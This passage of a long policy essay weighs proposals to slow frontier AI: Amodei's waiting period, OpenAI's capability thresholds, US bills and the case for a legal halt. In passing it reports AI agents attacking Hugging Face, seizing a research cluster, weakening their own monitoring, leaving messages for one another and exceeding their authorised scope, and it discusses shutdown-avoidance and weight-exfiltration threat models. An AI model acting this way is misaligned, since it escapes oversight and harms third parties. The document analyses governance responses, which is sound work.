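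Anthropic committed to the step at once, and OpenAI followed. In October Anthropic agreed to an assessment by METR, one of the two groups that had investigated the Hugging Face attack. A month later METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Outsiders would struggle to establish this themselves, because they cannot tell from a new model's test scores how much of the work its predecessor did. But Diario TI, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic withheld much of the evidence from publication for commercial reasons, so outside readers have to take much of the finding on trust.

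Mowshowitz says the companies have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised because they want to protect their intellectual property. METR, one such evaluator, sees only what a company agrees to show it. A statute could help by letting evaluators demand records and requiring them to keep those records confidential, as federal law does for bank examiners.

Access alone would not be enough. When the Federal Reserve reviewed the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, it found that its supervisors had identified weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. An embedded evaluator who finds that agents are leaving one another messages needs to report to someone with the authority to stop the run.

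### The waiting period

Amodei's most original proposal concerns using one model to build the next. He describes this recursive self-improvement as a spectrum, from routine jobs such as writing code to filter data to a model building its successor without human involvement or understanding. He thinks that no model can build its successor alone yet, but that one may be able to soon.

He would separate the two with a delay. After training a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities, a company could not use it to improve the capabilities of future frontier models for an initial period of perhaps 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could extend the period substantially, according to passages that Häggström quotes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). Safety work would be exempt. Researchers would spend the delay studying the new model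 before using it to help design another.

The effect depends on how long a company takes to build a successor. If building takes *B* days and the wait lasts *W* days, the company can complete 365 / (*B* + *W*) generations a year, assuming it needs each model to help build the next. The table shows the results for three illustrative building times.

| Days to build a successor | Generations a year with no wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 60-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
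|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 52 | 17 | 5.4 | 3.8 |
| 30 | 12 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 180 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

With a 30-day cycle, about 12 generations fit in a year, compared with about 8 if a 14-day wait is added and about 3 with a 90-day wait. With a 180-day cycle, the 14-day wait makes hardly any difference, and the 90-day wait removes only a third of the generations. The rule would therefore slow companies little while people do most of the work, and slow them more as automation shortened the cycle. However quickly a company built each model, it could get through no more than about four generations a year under a 90-day wait, or 26 under a 14-day wait. Amodei compares the rule to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which absorbs neutrons so that the chain reaction does not run away.

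The calculation counts only generations, and a company could respond by making each generation a bigger improvement. It could also keep using older models during the wait, starting a new model every month with help from the latest one to have cleared its 90 days, and so release as many models as before. But any improvement would take 120 days instead of 30 to feed into the next generation, and Amodei wants to slow that feedback loop.

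It is uncertain how much the rule would slow companies today. Scale AI, which helps other companies build AI systems, has developed RSI Bench, a test covering ten parts of building a more advanced model. The researchers gave models a working baseline for each task and asked them to improve it. The best performer, GPT-6.2 Astra, improved on the baselines by 29.7%, Claude Fable 5.2 by 27.4% and Grok 4.7 by 4.7%, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫代伊呼吁限制AI递归式自我改进，RSI Bench测试称当前模型尚不具备该能力* (2026), a Chinese report based on a WIRED article. All the models struggled with pretraining, the stage that produces the basic model. They also tended to take shortcuts and to give up when they hit a problem.

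These results suggest that no model can yet run the whole cycle, but METR's finding suggests that people working with AI already complete it faster. A waiting period adopted now would probably slow development only slightly for some time, which is an argument for passing it early, while compliance is easy.

Anthropic has adopted a shorter version for itself, alongside a six-week delay to its next large training run. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model in research aimed at making future models more capable. Safety and security work can begin as soon as the company approves the model for internal use, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. The 14 days start when training ends, so if approval took ten days, the rule would delay capability research by only four more. Amodei calls the measure an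 experiment and says the period may grow.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, who thinks companies should stop altogether, was scathing about Anthropic's 14-day wait. If six more generations would bring AI to the point where nobody could stop it, waiting 14 days for each would delay that point by only 84 days. The 90-day wait that Amodei wants Congress to require would delay it by 540 days, or about a year and a half. The objection is therefore much stronger against Anthropic's current practice than against Amodei's proposal. Häggström argues that a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance of delay without waiting for its competitors.

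Fourteen days is also short for the study that the wait is supposed to allow. OpenAI took about eight weeks after the first signs of trouble in late May to discover that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. A team that was looking for trouble would have been faster, and one case can't establish how long the wait should be, but this one supports 60 days more than 14.

### What counts as a new model, and as safety work

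The waiting period would apply to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", so companies would have an incentive to avoid producing one. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. If a regulator compared each model only with the one before, a company could make a large advance in a series of small steps and never have to wait. The statute could prevent this by requiring the regulator to compare each new model with the last one that had completed a wait. It would also have to cover unfinished models, since a company can save a copy partway through training and use it before the waiting period begins.

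The exemption for safety work is harder to draft, because the same research often makes a model both safer and more useful. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used people's ratings to train models to do what users intended, a central aim of alignment research. Human judges preferred the answers of one of the resulting models, which had 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Under Amodei's rule, a company could presumably have called that project safety work and gained a much better product from it.

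Removing the exemption would be worse. Safety researchers would lose access to the newest model during the period set aside for studying it, and would have to monitor it with weaker tools. A narrower exemption seems more practical. The company could register its safety projects in advance, keep the new model away from the code and data for its next training run, and log what the model did. Embedded evaluators could then check the logs. Some capability research would still get through under a safety label, but a company could hardly hide the automation of its whole development process in a list of safety projects.

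### Who would police the companies, and the regulator

Anthropic currently decides for itself when a model advances the frontier and which research is exempt. Amodei agrees that self-regulation by large technology companies is not a complete solution. He wants binding rules like those for aircraft and medicines, because one company that ignored a voluntary standard could endanger everyone.

Others doubt that Anthropic's lobbying matches the essay. Charlie Bullock of the legal research organisation LawAI argued that the lobbying aims at minimal oversight. According to Diario TI, TechCrunch recalled that a draft bill from Anthropic, which became public in October, would have overridden state AI laws. In the essay, however, Amodei wrote that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals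 training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). He also opposes any weakening of companies' liability for harm. Congress will learn which position Anthropic really holds when there is a bill with blocking powers that the company can support or oppose.

Some critics also suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit its established companies. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argued that only large laboratories can afford the lawyers such rules require, so incumbents would write them and shut out newcomers. According to Scientific American, sceptics had already read Anthropic's call in June for an option to pause as business strategy, since it came days after the company had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public.

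A start-up that builds products on other companies' models would not have to comply with Amodei's rules, but one that tried to build a frontier model would, and audits would add to its already very large costs. The waiting period might instead help the leading company's competitors. If it applied only to a model more capable than any other in the industry, the leader would have to wait while the others caught up, so an incumbent that wanted protection from competition would be unlikely to choose that trigger. All companies would wait equally if the trigger were an advance on a company's own previous model.

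Le Pogam also complained that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. That is a fair criticism of the blocking power, which a president could use against a company he disliked. The waiting period gives officials less discretion because it would be the same length for every company, at least until an agency extended it. A statute could require the agency to publish its reasons for each extension and give companies a quick appeal to a court.

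### OpenAI's limits on AI relative to people

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by its chief executive Sam Altman, its president Greg Brockman and the company. The proposal calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman and Brockman argue that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if its abilities went far beyond what they could understand. This is a significant concession, because many developers have treated alignment as the solution to loss of control.

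The companies would agree on a series of capability thresholds. Before its models crossed one, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. The limits could rise as safety techniques improved and people became more capable. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the test for the first threshold should be whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. A strict version of this test could be awkward for OpenAI, whose agents weakened its monitoring in October.

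OpenAI would base the thresholds on perplexity, together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. The model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gave probability *p* to the token that actually came next, that token's surprisal is −log₂ *p* bits. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average surprisal per token. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have an average surprisal of 2 bits and a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

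Perplexity tends to fall steadily as developers make models larger and train them longer, so it could serve as a common measure. Amodei welcomed it as a step towards one. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, whose essay of 22 November prepared the proposal, acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). One reason is that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose that two equally good models each accumulate 200 bits of surprise over the same passage. The model that divides it into 100 tokens has a perplexity of 4, while the one that divides it into 50 has a perplexity of 16. Counting surprise per character would solve this problem, but the companies would also have to use the same text and make sure that no model had seen it in training.

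Perplexity also does not capture abilities that come from reasoning step by step, as Pachocki concedes. A developer could therefore stay below a threshold and still make its model much better at hacking or research. Perplexity also does not show how far a model is ahead of people. Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even fairly small language models beat humans at predicting the next token, though they were far from superintelligent. Comparisons of AI with people would therefore have to rely mostly on the other tests.

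InfoCom reports that outsiders cannot verify the perplexity figures OpenAI has published for its models, because they come from the company's internal code. The post also leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments would have, although OpenAI says that society should decide how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Antitrust law could also impede an agreement among companies to slow down, because it restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce. Amodei noted in September that some forms of coordination would need government support for legal reasons.

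Even so, OpenAI's reason for wanting a common standard is credible. It paused training and testing of its most capable models in September and says it lost ground to competitors as a result. A company has less reason to pause again if it expects its rivals to continue.

### The bills in Congress

None of the intermediate bills had become law by early December 2026. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, is the most developed. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced it in September 2025, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee. The bill would create a testing programme in the Energy Department for models above its threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over material such as code, training data and model weights. Anyone who deployed a model without complying would face a penalty of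 at least $1 million a day. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The bill would give the government a great deal of information but little control. A developer would have to take part in the tests but would not have to pass them before releasing a model. The bill defines "deploy" as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody, so a company could train a model of any size and use it internally to build the next one without triggering the ban. The energy secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within about a year, which could lead to stronger powers. The minimum penalty of $1 million a day comes to $365 million a year, which might not deter a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, though the actual penalty could be higher.

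The FRONTIER Act combines audits with a power to intervene, which addresses the complaint that audits lack enforcement power. The timing of the audits would matter as much as the power to intervene. An audit of OpenAI in June 2026 might have found the warning signs from late May, and an order to stop testing would then have prevented the July break-ins. An audit earlier in the spring would not have found those signs. Periodic audits are better for checking whether a company's procedures are adequate than for catching a fast-moving incident, so the power to intervene would be more useful if evaluators or mandatory incident reports could also trigger it.

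The AI Kill Switch Act addresses shutting systems down. Any such rule helps only after somebody has noticed a problem. By the time OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm in July, the agents controlled a research cluster, and they might have been able to reach a shutdown system on the same network. A useful law would require developers to keep the shutdown controls separate, rehearse a shutdown, and name the people who can order one at any hour. It could not recall a copy of the weights that had already left the company.

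The Great American AI Act is still a draft. A federal bill's effect on state law could matter as much as the duties it contains. If Congress passed weak duties and barred states from adding to them, developers could have fewer obligations than they do now. Amodei's floor would avoid that, but companies would have to comply with several sets of rules.

### The White House accord

The leading companies have jointly signed only one of these measures, and it has no legal force. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. Amodei says it also advocated steps similar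 to embedded evaluators.

A court could not punish a company simply for breaking its promises under the accord, but the company might still be punished for misleading people. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and shareholders can sue a listed company, which Anthropic has been since November, over false statements about its safety practices. A developer that openly withdrew from the accord would probably be safe from both.

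The table compares the main mechanisms. "Binding if enacted" means that Congress would have to pass a law first.

| Measure | Trigger | Who decides | Legal force | Power to stop a training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's tests and capability thresholds | Training, internal use or release of a frontier model | A regulator or qualified agency | Binding if enacted | Yes |
| Amodei's waiting period | A frontier model with significantly greater capabilities | The law sets the first period, and an agency can extend it | Binding if enacted | No, but the new model cannot help to build its successor |
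| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier | Anthropic | Voluntary experiment | No |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | Continuous access | Evaluators report, and the company decides | Voluntary | No |
| OpenAI's capability limits | A model is about to cross an agreed threshold | Companies, through shared standards, with government's role left open | None so far | Only if the companies agree to hold back |
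| S. 2938 | More than 10²⁶ training operations | The energy secretary | Binding if enacted | No, it restricts deployment |
| White House accord | A company signs | The company, with internal and external auditors | Voluntary | No |

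## The case for a legal halt

Supporters of a halt disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, but most of them argue from the same few claims:

1. AI may soon become more capable than people can control.
2. If people lost control of such a system, they might never get it back.
3. Researchers need time to learn how to keep control, and the current pace does not leave enough.
4. No company can provide that time by stopping alone.
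5. The law must therefore stop all of them.

Someone could accept everything on this list except the last line. Amodei nearly does, since he wants the law to slow every frontier developer but opposes a pause.

### Whether capability could outrun control

The bleakest version of the argument is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California. The book argues that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone on Earth. Developers adjust a model's numbers until it scores well in training, rather than writing goals into it, and many different goals could produce the same scores. A model might have learned to help people or only to do whatever earns approval, and its developer would see the same behaviour either way. The difference would appear later,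 once the model was capable enough to have options it never had in training.

The attack on Hugging Face supports part of this. OpenAI had trained its agents to score well, and hundreds of them pursued a score in ways nobody wanted. But the aim was mundane, and some agents declined to take part. The Anthropic research model that stopped once it concluded its target was real is also evidence against the idea that training almost always goes wrong. The incidents are good evidence that unintended behaviour occurs at today's level of ability, but weak evidence that extinction is nearly certain.

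A halt can be justified without near-certainty of disaster. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who signed the 2023 letter, told the Associated Press that building superintelligence was "comparable to playing Russian roulette", in which usually one of six chambers is loaded. In 2024 Geoffrey Hinton put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within 30 years at 10 to 20%. Amodei has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at one in four. These figures are judgements, since there are no past cases of superintelligence from which to calculate the risk. Amodei's estimate deserves attention because he opposes a halt, although sceptics reply that talk of danger also advertises the power of his product.

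Some employees go further than their companies. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, supported the Sanders and Casar bill, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, said that an existential catastrophe was the most likely result of the current path, according to Global News. Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". These people may have seen models that the public has not, but they are too few to show what their thousands of colleagues believe.

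### How fast AI is taking over AI research

How soon control might fail depends largely on how much AI research AI can do. The critical blog Tech Trenches reports that, by Anthropic's index, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it.

If AI did a share *s* of a project instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the project would run 1 / (1 − *s*) times as fast. A share of 26% would make it only 1.35 times as fast, 50% would double its pace, and 90% would make it ten times as fast. Because the tasks left to people limit the overall pace, automation could advance for a long time with modest effects before the effects became large. Real AI work takes time, which lowers these figures, but AI also helps with tasks it does not lead, which raises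 them.

In its public risk report for August, Anthropic put the sustained speed-up of its work from AI at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less certain in a private version, where it thought it plausible that the true figure was already higher. METR read both versions and judged that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration, as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

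METR's staff then spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and published their estimate on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They compared how quickly Anthropic's models improved on a combined index of benchmarks before and after October 2025. The table draws on two summaries of their findings, Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

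| What METR looked at | Speed-up | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | About 2x | METR would not be surprised by 1.3x or 3x |
| Anthropic's models on the index | 1.9x | The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5x to 2.8x |
| The same index, analysed in other ways | 1.1x to 2.9x | The result depends on the analyst's choices |
| Models from all developers | 1.4x | Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its rivals may tune their models more to benchmarks |
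| Staff estimates of their own productivity | Up to 12x | The polls were informal, and faster individuals do not make a whole company equally fast |

METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. By that estimate, if the pace doubled, Anthropic would now be working at about 1.2 times its old speed without AI's help. But the index favours tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. Anthropic's researchers also used Claude mostly as an assistant and seldom let it work alone.

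Outsiders have trouble confirming any of this. Zvi Mowshowitz, who finds the acceleration obvious, concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump. The clearest evidence comes from unreleased models, and Anthropic removed much of it from METR's publication. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that the details could show other companies how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His reason is plausible, but withholding the details could also help Anthropic protect its lead.

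Even a real doubling would not amount to a runaway. Suppose the next generation of models takes six months to build, and each generation cuts the time for the following one by a fifth. Ten generations would take about 27 months instead of 60, and the total would stay under 30 months however many followed. In practice, chips and slow experiments would set a limit. If the remaining problems became harder as fast as the tools improved, every generation would still take six months. Cunningham and colleagues argued in September 2026 that the feedback loops were still too weak. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, though it had no confidence in that conclusion.

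In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's earlier evidence was weaker still. In May, METR (2026) found that the staff survey in the company's February report revealed little about overall risk, partly because the sample was so small.

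Forecasters have also underestimated how much AI research would speed up. Ryan Greenblatt, who summarized the inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to thezvi. A legislature that waits for experts to agree could therefore act late. The evidence suggests that AI research is getting faster, but Congress cannot yet determine from it whether a loss of control is one year away or twenty.

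### Whether anyone could undo the harm

Governments usually learn from accidents. After a plane crash, for example, they ground the model, find the fault and let the repaired planes fly again. Supporters of a halt argue that this approach could fail with advanced AI, because the first serious loss of control might leave nobody able to fix the fault.

Russell explains the mechanism with a robot ordered to fetch coffee. The robot cannot fetch the coffee if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, even if nobody gave it a survival instinct. Almost any goal would give a system the same reason. A sufficiently capable system could act on it by copying its weights to computers outside its developer's control. Officials would then have to find every copy while the system worked against them.

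Nothing in 2026 went that far. OpenAI's agents took over a research cluster before the alarm went off, but they were not trying to keep it. Amodei warned in September that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar flaws might take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. People could probably recover from such a disaster, so even this forecast falls well short of extinction.

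The risk of extinction makes wrongly allowing AI research a worse mistake than wrongly halting it, because Congress can lift a halt but nobody can reverse an extinction. Yoshua Bengio has argued that even a 1% chance of such an outcome would be unacceptable. In his Senate speech of 2 December, Sanders conceded that his critics might be right but said, "I would rather be safe than sorry" (Common Dreams, 2026).

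The size of the risk matters less to this argument than whether a halt would reduce it. Suppose a halt lowered the chance of human extinction from 10% to 8%. With about 8 billion people alive, the expected saving would be about 160 million lives. But if a halt left the risk at 10%, it would save nobody, and if it handed the lead to a less careful developer, the risk could rise. A halt would also do irreversible harm, such as the deaths of patients whom a delayed medicine would have saved.

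### What researchers would do with the time

A pause helps only if people learn something during it. Amodei thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because the models of that time could not deceive people or attack computer systems to any significant degree, so researchers would have had little to study. He compares studying them to investigating human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models show these behaviours, and he believes even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well.

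His comparison can also count against a short halt. If superintelligence would differ from today's models as much as today's differ from those of 2023, researchers might again be studying bacteria. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue that methods tested on weaker systems could fail on the first one powerful enough to escape, and that nobody would get a second attempt. Anyone who accepts this should want a halt of many years, during which researchers develop a much better theory of how these systems work.

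Some evidence suggests that delay produces useful work. Anthropic moved more than 100 employees from its main capabilities teams to alignment and security, and fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Security flaws suit a short delay because engineers can list them and repair them one by one. Alignment is harder to schedule because nobody knows how long some problems will take to understand. OpenAI, for example, could not satisfactorily explain why its agents had weakened its monitoring in October, and finding an explanation could take weeks or years.

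The speed of capability research makes the need for time more pressing. If capabilities advance twice as fast while safety research stays at its old pace, safety researchers have half as long to prepare for each new level of ability. AI can speed up safety research too, so the real gap may be smaller. But METR measured progress on tasks whose answers are easy to check, and it is hard to check whether a model's goals are what they appear to be.

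### Why one company's pause is not enough

The date on which AI becomes dangerous depends on the fastest developer. Suppose one company would build a dangerous system in 12 months and its closest rival in 14. If the first company stopped forever, it would delay the danger by only two months. The company would lose its business, while everyone else would share the small benefit. Economists call this a collective-action problem because every participant might prefer that all of them stop, but each has a reason to continue.

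In the summer of 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier developers signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed. According to the full text in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories wrote that every company and country was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI research, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The letter is strong evidence that employees see how competition discourages any one developer from slowing alone, but it does not show that they support a halt.

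In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires as its models improve. It dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new policy, the company would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy therefore excludes a pause in a close race, when the old pledge mattered most.

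OpenAI has stopped work, but only after things had gone wrong. Besides its training pauses in August and September, it shelved the October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Reuters account of reporting by the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI kept competing, though, and by early December GPT-6.2 Astra was at the top of Scale AI's test of AI research skills.

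Anthropic moved the initial training of its next model from November to January, although no incident had prompted the delay. Amodei said the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by then, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He called a six-week delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. That narrow gap also limits what the delay can achieve alone, since a rival could reach the same point within a few months however long Anthropic waits.

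Critics doubt that outsiders can tell whether the delay happened. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the training begin, and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Meanwhile, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei first called for a slowdown, and two more models in November, shortly before it listed its shares.

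A reasonable reply is that the companies' delays were real and set them back. Anthropic disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share sale. A false statement there carries legal risk, so even Tech Trenches believes the company postponed something. Amodei also says that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up much of a lead of several months. OpenAI says it lost ground through its pause in September. Anthropic's share price is a poor guide to how far the delays set the company back. It rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, but a major index was adding the company that day, which forced some funds to buy.

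So the companies have probably made real sacrifices, for weeks or months at a time and on terms they set themselves. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's September call for a slowdown, but Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and President Trump did not. Supporting a slowdown in principle requires little of the companies until one of them has to stop before the others.

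### From a common rule to a halt

If no company can stop alone, a rule should bind them all, but a waiting period or a licensing system would also do that. Supporters of a halt therefore need a further reason to choose the strictest option, and they usually argue that lesser rules would come too late or require knowledge that nobody has. Sanders compares the situation to racing towards a cliff, where a driver should brake instead of easing off the accelerator. Phil Aroneanu, who runs the advocacy group Irreplaceable, told the Associated Press that a pause would give a slow Congress time to write good legislation.

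Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* made a similar criticism of Amodei when he still wanted to begin with transparency laws and add stronger ones later. It objected that his own forecast left only a year or two before powerful AI arrived, too little time to legislate in stages. Amodei recognises the problem in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

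But Congress would be just as slow to pass a halt. A short statute stopping large training runs for a fixed period would be easier to write than a licensing system but harder to pass. If a milder law could pass two years earlier, it might prevent more harm than a stricter one passed after the danger had arrived.

Amodei gives three reasons for opposing a pause: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he thinks developers can build it safely. To find out which matters most, Mowshowitz asks in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* whether Amodei would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. The answer would show whether they disagree mainly about rivals abroad or about whether the technology can be made safe at the current pace. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible, but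 Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how the company would find that out. A statute could supply one by naming test results that would trigger a halt. Congress could then act on most of the argument for a halt without having to decide that research should stop now.

An immediate halt makes the most sense to someone who believes the danger could arrive before such tests exist. This view is defensible because developers keep discovering their agents' misconduct late, but the evidence on the speed of AI research does not establish whether it is correct.

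### Public opinion and the campaign for a freeze

Supporters of a halt often say the public backs them. In the September poll by the Associated Press and NORC, 64% of Americans said that AI had been developing "too fast". The Associated Press' article doesn't include the full question or the sample size, but the quoted answer concerns only speed. Someone worried about jobs, electricity bills or children's use of chatbots could give it without having thought about superintelligence. The answer also doesn't show what people would accept to slow AI down. Some may want limits on its development but not a halt.

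More specific questions produce answers that are easier to interpret. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025. About 64% said either that superhuman AI should wait until it was proven safe and controllable or that nobody should ever develop it. This is closer to support for a halt, but the figure combines people who would accept superhuman AI once it met those conditions with people who want a permanent ban, and the sponsor had an interest in the result. In a Gallup survey of about 3,000 adults that spring, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Gallup did mention a drawback, but its question was about rules rather than a halt.

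Irreplaceable, a group launched in August 2026, is trying to turn this unease into support for a halt. It organised a national walkout for 20 October, and *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists Public Citizen, the Sunrise Movement and National Nurses United among its partners. In early December, the group began a campaign costing more than $1 million for a stop to all frontier AI development. Its demands range from "Freeze AI Now" on the walkout page to, on its home page, "a slowdown" that would prevent systems posing existential risks. The milder wording is probably closer to what most poll respondents want.

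Critics question how spontaneous the movement is. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an ‘anti AI’ campaign* reports that the group pays organisers $2,000 a week, does not name its donors, and shares a strategist with the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation. Paid organisers are common in American campaigns and do not weaken the argument for a halt. The secrecy about donors is a better reason for concern, because the group accuses a few rich executives of deciding everyone's future.

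The group's education fund, Public Citizen and two other organisations have also asked a California court to stop five leading developers from building and releasing new models, arguing that the developers are creating a public nuisance, according to Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI*. One of the other plaintiffs, the Alliance for Secure AI, had called for a more measured approach than the Sanders and Casar bill. A court order would not need the president's signature, but a judge would have to be willing to stop much of an industry over harm that has mostly not happened yet.

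Irreplaceable models its campaign on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. In 1980 the defence analyst Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The Nation's *Freeze AI!* (2026) recounts that the idea was simple enough for people without technical training to debate, and that about two years later an estimated one million people rallied for it in New York. Voters approved it in most places where it was on the ballot.

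The nuclear freeze never became binding law. The House passed a non-binding resolution supporting it in 1983, and Ronald Reagan, who opposed it, won 49 states the following year. He later signed a treaty that eliminated a class of missiles, and historians still argue over how much credit the movement deserves. *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement* (Rothman, 2026) quotes the columnist Charles Krauthammer, who called the freeze "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity". Forsberg's proposal would have bound both superpowers, while an act of Congress would directly stop only developers within reach of American law.

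Timing is a harder problem for the campaign. Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* aims to build a coalition in 2027, make AI an election issue in 2028, and have binding rules in force by 1 January 2030. The schedule is realistic for a mass movement and allows for a new president in 2029. But Amodei fears that a swarm of agents could seize much of the internet before the end of 2027. If he is right, the freeze would take effect more than two years too late.

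## The case against a legal halt

Some opponents of a halt doubt that AI is close to escaping human control. Others take the danger seriously but think a halt would lead to too many deaths, or even make the danger worse.

### Forgone benefits

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, responded to the Sanders and Casar plan on the day they announced it. In the statement from ITIF (2026), its president, Daniel Castro, argued that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs and scientific research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. He called the benefits "already tangible" and said that "many of the most dire risks remain speculative". He wanted safety research, testing and security work to continue alongside development, and warned that a halt would give China an advantage.

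Castro compares the benefits of current AI with the risks of future AI. But a pause on new models would preserve most of those benefits, and the medical breakthroughs it would delay are about as speculative as the disasters it might prevent. His comparison is stronger if the law also covers existing models. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has traits the bill would ban. If courts agreed, people would lose tools they rely on.

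In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan estimates how much customers would lose from delay. In Gan's model, a developer first spends all its computing power on safety research and then resumes development. If the research stage lasts 7.5 months, customers lose 4.1% of the value of the developer's services over five years. If safety research is less productive, so that it takes all the developer's computing power for a year and most of it afterwards, customers lose 13% over five years and receive nothing for the first two years. These figures rest on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and leave out any cures that arrive late. Customers would lose less at first under a legal pause that let companies keep selling their existing models.

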